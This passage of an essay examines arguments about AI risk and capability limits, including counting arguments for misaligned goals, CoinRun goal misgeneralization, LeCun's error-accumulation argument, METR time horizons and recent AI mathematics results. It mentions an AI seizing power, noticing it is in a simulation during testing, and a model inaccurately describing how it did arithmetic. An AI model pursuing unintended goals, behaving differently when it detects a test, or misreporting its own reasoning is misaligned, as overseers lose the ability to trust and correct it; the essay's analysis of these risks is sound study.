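A weaker version of the argument doesn't assume that training picks a goal at random. Training rewards a system for what it does, so it can't distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behavior throughout training. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to collect a coin in a video game called CoinRun, where the coin was always at the far right of the level. A program whose goal was to get the coin would have scored the same as one whose goal was to reach the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the right.

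Another version of the argument counts only the goals that fit the training, not all conceivable goals. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay on why AI is likely to be lethal is closer to this version, and Gyges calls its argument better but still a counting argument. This version needs an account of the process that determines which of those goals the system ends up with.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals, of which 10 are safe and 990 are not. A goal picked at random would have a 1 percent chance of being safe. If training eliminates 900 of the unsafe goals because they cause visibly bad behavior, 10 safe goals and 90 unsafe ones remain. The chance of a safe goal then depends on which kind training tends to produce.

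| How training chooses among the remaining 100 goals | Chance of a safe goal |
|---|---|
| Every goal is equally likely | 10% |
| Each safe goal is 30 times as likely as each unsafe one | 77% |
| Each unsafe goal is 5 times as likely as each safe one | 2% |

Someone might defend the second row by arguing that ordinary human aims are easier to learn because human writing is full of them. A defense of the third might be that training favors simple goals, and "get a high score" is simpler than "do what people really want". Both are claims about the process that researchers can investigate.

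Image classifiers give us a good reason not to assume that every remaining goal is equally likely. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs and now sees ten new pictures. There are 1,024 ways to label them, all consistent with its training, and only 11 of those get at least nine right. If the network were equally likely to choose any of them, it would do that well about 1 percent of the time. Good networks routinely get at least nine right because their inductive bias favors patterns that also hold for new pictures.

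The forecaster can answer that the new pictures resemble the old ones, whereas an AI with a real opportunity to seize power would be in a situation unlike any in its training. The CoinRun program also did well until the researchers moved the coin. Its developers could have fixed the problem by putting the coin in different places during training, which would have given the two goals different scores. Doing the same for a takeover is much harder, because developers can't safely give an AI a real chance to seize power. They can only simulate one, and a capable AI may notice that it is in a simulation.

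### Asking what does the choosing

A counting argument has no record of past results to support it, unlike the forecast that a chess champion will win. The argument assumes that the process treats all possibilities alike, so a listener who asks about the process is asking for a missing premise, not extra detail. The question is fair to ask of anyone who argues from a count, including optimists who say extinction is unlikely because it is only one of many possible futures.

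The answer can be short. For a lottery, "The machine mixes the balls" is enough. For a protein, it may be enough to show that similar proteins do useful work.

To estimate how often training gives an AI an unintended goal, researchers could train 100 copies of a model from different random starting points until they all score equally well, then test them in a situation where the intended and unintended goals lead to different behavior. If 20 of the copies pursue the unintended goal, then 20 percent is a much better estimate for that kind of model and training than one based on the share of possible minds that have that goal. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether the figure rises or falls as models become more capable.

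## Claims that AI cannot do something

An argument from ignorance is only as strong as the chance that people would have found the missing explanation or obstacle if it existed. A skeptic might use such an argument to claim that a language model will never write a great novel, because nobody can explain how it would, and an enthusiast might use one to answer that it will, because nobody can name anything that would stop it.

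People are usually unlikely to know in advance how AI will gain an ability or what will prevent it. Developers train a model and then test it to find out what it can do, so an ability often appears before anyone can explain it. Barriers can also go unnoticed until engineers run into them. Many developers of self-driving cars knew of no obstacle they couldn't overcome and wrongly expected to finish by about 2020.

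### Turing's reply to the skeptics of 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, such as be kind, have a sense of humor, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience or do something really new. He wrote that people usually gave no support for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, each of which did one narrow job and was useless for anything slightly different. He compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

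He added that a few years earlier, people who were told what digital computers could do, but not how they worked, had refused to believe it. They were wrong, and the lack of an explanation did not justify their disbelief.

Turing also answered the argument that machines can't behave like people because no complete set of laws governs human behavior. He wrote that people can only search for such laws and can never say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws." He had written a small program that replied to one 16-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a new number. If people can fail to find the rules of a small program, their failure to find the rules of human behavior is weak evidence that there are none.

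This reply doesn't show that machines can think, and Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view. He predicted that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30 percent of the time in five minutes of typed conversation. His date was more than 20 years too early. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. Turing had good reason to reject claims that a machine could never do something, but that reason gave him no way to work out when a machine would do it.

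### Does AI need a model of the brain?

A bare list of impossible tasks gives a reader nothing to check. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), do better, because they say what the obstacle is. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as intelligent as people, is impossible for mathematical reasons. In simplified form, the argument has four premises:

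1. The only way to engineer an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts how it will behave.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.

They use "complex system" to mean something like the weather or a living cell. Its parts keep changing how they affect one another, its behavior depends on its surroundings, and tiny differences can grow into large ones. They compare an AGI to a perpetual motion machine and say that engineers will never match even the general intelligence of a crow.

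The first two premises are the weakest. People turned wolves into sheepdogs without a mathematical model of a dog, by breeding from the animals that did what they wanted. Training a neural network is more like breeding than like designing a bridge, because developers need a way to score what the network does but don't need equations for how a person thinks. A defender of the argument could reply that a wolf is already an intelligent, complex system, while a network is only a program. That is true, but it doesn't establish the first premise, that a program can become intelligent only by copying the brain.

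The researchers who named the field in the 1950s conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects in *Artificial Intelligence* that these optimists never supported the conjecture. The criticism is fair, but today's developers don't depend on the conjecture, because they don't describe the skills a network learns in training.

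The second premise also conflates two meanings of "emulate". A computer can't predict the weather in a particular town three months from now, but it can simulate storms that behave much like real ones. Likewise, an AI doesn't have to predict what a particular person would do to do a job well. Landgrebe and Smith have replied to critics that producing output like a complex system's is not the same as being one. That distinction matters much less to whether a machine can prove a theorem or break into a network than to whether it has a mind.

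The comparison with perpetual motion fails for a similar reason. The law of conservation of energy applies to every machine, whatever its design. Landgrebe and Smith would need a principle that covers every way of producing intelligence, including methods nobody has thought of. Driesch's proof of vitalism failed because it lacked a principle of this kind.

Landgrebe and Smith also held that game-playing programs aren't intelligent because they can't solve problems unlike those they have encountered before. General-purpose models have since solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved. Landgrebe and Smith could still say that mathematics is tidy, unlike looking after children in a playground. That claim is narrower than the one in their book, and people can test it.

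### LeCun's argument about errors

In talks from 2023 onward, Yann LeCun argued that language models of the usual kind were doomed to fail at long outputs. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the text from which they choose the next. Suppose each step has a chance *e* of going wrong in a way that spoils the answer. If the errors are independent and the model can't recover from them, the chance that an output of *n* steps is correct is

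(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each step has a 1 percent chance of error, a 100-step task succeeds about 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-step task succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun said that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

Because LeCun named a mechanism, other researchers could see which assumption to challenge. The formula assumes that no error is repaired. If a system repairs 99 percent of its errors, the rate of unrepaired errors per step drops from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, and a 1,000-step sequence succeeds about 90 percent of the time.

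| Share of errors the system repairs | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | Almost never |
| 90% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing errors lets a system complete longer tasks, but the system will still fail at a long enough task unless it repairs every error.

In mathematics, a system can come very close to catching every error. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that the formal proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If one line in a million contained an uncaught error, the chance that all 17 million lines would be correct would be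 about one in 24 million. The proof succeeded because Lean rejects an invalid step, and its writer can try again.

LeCun's defenders can reasonably say that a language model working with a proof checker is the redesign he called for, since it does more than write one token after another. But then his argument is about only one way of using language models, and it never showed that AI built on them would fail at long tasks. The argument still applies where nothing reliably catches the errors, as in a long legal strategy whose flaws might not show for years.

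### Longer and longer tasks

If accumulating errors set a fixed limit on the length of tasks AI can finish, that length should have stopped growing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks it with the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

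In the simplest version of LeCun's model, unrepaired errors occur at a constant rate, and halving that rate doubles the time horizon. A rise in the time horizon from one hour to 27 would mean that models now leave about one twenty-seventh as many fatal errors unrepaired per hour of human work. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

Under the same model, a system that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks would succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 9 hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Someone can therefore accept all of METR's figures and still say that AI isn't reliable enough to run a power station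 unsupervised.

### Doubts about original mathematics

Until recently, many people said language models couldn't do original mathematics because they only recombine what people have already written. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked the leading models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi remembers people gloating about it.

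In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to mathematical research. However many times AI systems fail at a task, a later one might succeed, and a single success is enough to refute the claim that AI can't do it.

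On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63 percent were fully solved and another 27 percent were solved in special cases. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems no fast method can improve even slightly on the standard approximations. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

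Djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The count includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI, so it doesn't measure what AI can do alone. Ranking the problems was sensible because a raw total can mislead. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of Erdős's problems were reclassified from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier without anyone noticing.

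Some skeptics fell back on the claim that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a computer might do by trying many cases. Counterexamples made up 21 percent of OpenAI's October results. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, they made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Others questioned how new the results were. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender argued in September that the summer's mathematics was less novel than it looked. This may be true of particular results, and mathematicians can settle it case by case. But novelty is a matter of degree for people too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described a favorite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another. It appeared in OpenAI's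 October solutions to two unrelated problems. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", although the trick was known. The claim that this is mere recombination needs an account of what mathematicians do beyond recombination.

The model got results on fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. People chose those problems, and choosing a question worth answering may be a different skill from answering it.

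### Explaining abilities from inside the models

Researchers can explain some simple abilities in detail. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, 2023) shows how a tiny network adds numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. The network represents each number as an angle and combines the angles. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some parts of the network estimate the rough size of the answer while others work out that the last digit is 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the school method of carrying the one.

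Lindsey and colleagues reached a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those were short. An explanation of how a model finds a long, original proof would have to cover far more steps. Outsiders also lack much of the record. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of OpenAI's October proofs came with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts.

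The proofs can still be trusted, since a mathematician or a proof checker can confirm a proof without knowing how anyone found it. No one has yet fully explained how predicting text could lead to new mathematics, so a skeptic who required that explanation before believing it was possible would still not believe it. As with Driesch's larvae, researchers were unlikely to have a full explanation whether or not the ability was real, so the lack of one was almost no evidence against it.

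An explanation would still be useful, because it could show where an ability will fail. For example, someone who knows that a model estimates the size of a sum separately from its last digit can check for answers that end in the right digit but are ten too high.

### Failures that support a limit

The best evidence that AI cannot do something is a measured failure that persists as models improve. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge research on AI safety by having them pick the better of two proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that newer models scored near the 50 percent expected from guessing, with GPT-6.2 Astra below it.

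With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points, so these results don't show that models are getting worse at judging research. But luck is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap between the best model and humans, and the gap remained while models improved greatly at mathematics and coding.

A claim that AI cannot do something is more convincing when it combines a measured failure with a likely cause. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plausible cause of both failures is that developers improve models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. This is easy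 when a computer can check the answer, but nobody has an automatic check for good judgment.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reported in *GDPx* that the best model scored only 12 percent on their test of valuable professional work, which includes chip design, law and finance. This is weaker evidence, because one month's scores can't show that a failure persists. The score may also be low only because the researchers chose very hard tasks.

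Every such result needs a date. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent. The claim that AI couldn't solve these problems was nearly right in July 2025 but wrong by late 2026. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a six-month-old result describes models with about a third of today's horizon.

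A retest should use new questions, because the old ones may be in the training data. It should also give the model the tools and time it would have in actual use, because failing without a calculator, for example, shows little about an AI that always has one.

### What a trend can show

Enthusiasts often support their forecasts by pointing to a rising trend without explaining what drives it. Such a trend is evidence. If the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled many times, something has kept increasing it and probably won't stop immediately. But the trend doesn't show what the cause is or when it will stop.

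Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, extended the trend in January 2026 and guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a likely range of about 15 to 40. In March, she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her guess already looked much too low, because a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, though with a wide uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours. The tasks had changed, so this isn't a clean test, but the January forecast looks better now than it did in March.

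Over longer periods, differences in the assumed rate matter a great deal. At METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months, a 27-hour horizon would become about 89 hours in a year and 290 in two. With a doubling every 3.6 months, it would become about 270 hours in a year and 2,700 in two, which is more than a year of full-time work.

The estimated rate depends partly on the tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty about how long tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. The trend could also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, but checking this would require data that METR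 hasn't released.

It is also unclear how much improvement a doubling represents. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that AI ability has no scale like temperature's, where each extra degree is the same amount of heat. Going from one hour to two may be a bigger or smaller improvement than going from 10 hours to 20. A steady line on the graph therefore doesn't show that ability itself is growing exponentially.

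Test results may not carry over to ordinary work either. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from test scores with OpenAI's and Google's reports on real tasks inside their companies. For the same models at an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is a serious objection to reading "27 hours" as 27 hours of anyone's job, but it is less damaging to the trend. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work grew just as fast, they would be only 18 months behind. Naam says they are growing much more slowly, which would matter more than the gap, but the evidence so far covers only June to October.

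Expecting little change is also an extrapolation. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still unsolved a century after they were proposed. At that rate, about two problems in a list of 100 should be solved every three years. Djbinder counted 32 solved in six months. The lists differ, but that could not account for most of the gap. The old rate depended on human mathematicians doing the work, and it stopped being a good guide when that changed.

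### What could bend the line

A forecast that improves on extrapolating a trend has to name causes and constraints. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January update, attributes the faster recent growth in time horizons to reinforcement learning. A company that devotes 1 percent of its computing budget to reinforcement learning can increase that share up to 100-fold by moving resources from elsewhere, but one that already devotes half can only double it without a larger budget. The post therefore predicted that growth, then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027. By November the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year, so no slowdown had appeared, but the prediction has another year to run.

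Computing power and electricity set a similar constraint. Suppose a tenfold longer horizon takes ten times the computing power. Three more years of the present trend would then take 1,000 times as much, and a company that now uses 0.1 percent of its country's electricity would need all of it. But if better chips and methods multiplied what each unit of electricity could do by five every year, the company would need only eight times as much electricity as it uses now. A skeptic who says that power will run out and an enthusiast who says that it won't both have to estimate how fast demand will grow and how fast efficiency will improve.

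Models have also trained on much of the good writing available online. Developers can make more training data where a computer can check it, as with proofs and programs, so a shortage of data would probably slow progress in other subjects first. The difficulty of scoring some tasks also slows progress in those subjects. Epoch AI looked for signs that progress had sped up and found them mostly in programming and mathematics. If most jobs require judgment and developers can't find a way to score it, AI could keep improving at checkable tasks while remaining poor at running a company. If training on checkable tasks also improves judgment, the difficulty of scoring it would largely stop being a constraint.

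### A checklist for limit claims

Someone who says that AI can't do something should be able to answer these questions:

- Which systems does the claim cover: one model, all language models, or every machine anyone could build?
- What exactly is the task, and what would count as success?
- When did someone last test it, and with what tools, time and money?
- How well do people do on the same test?
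- Has the failure persisted in newer models that are better at other things?
- What is the likely obstacle, and how could developers get around it?
- What result would show that the claim is wrong, and when will someone test it again?

The claim "AI has no research taste" doesn't specify a task, an obstacle, or a result that would disprove it. A better version would be that in November 2026, leading models did about as well as guessing when choosing between pairs of AI safety proposals, while humans agree with experts about 77 percent of the time. The likely obstacle is that developers can't score research judgment automatically. The claim would be wrong if a model reached 77 percent on several hundred new pairs, and someone should run that test on each major model release.
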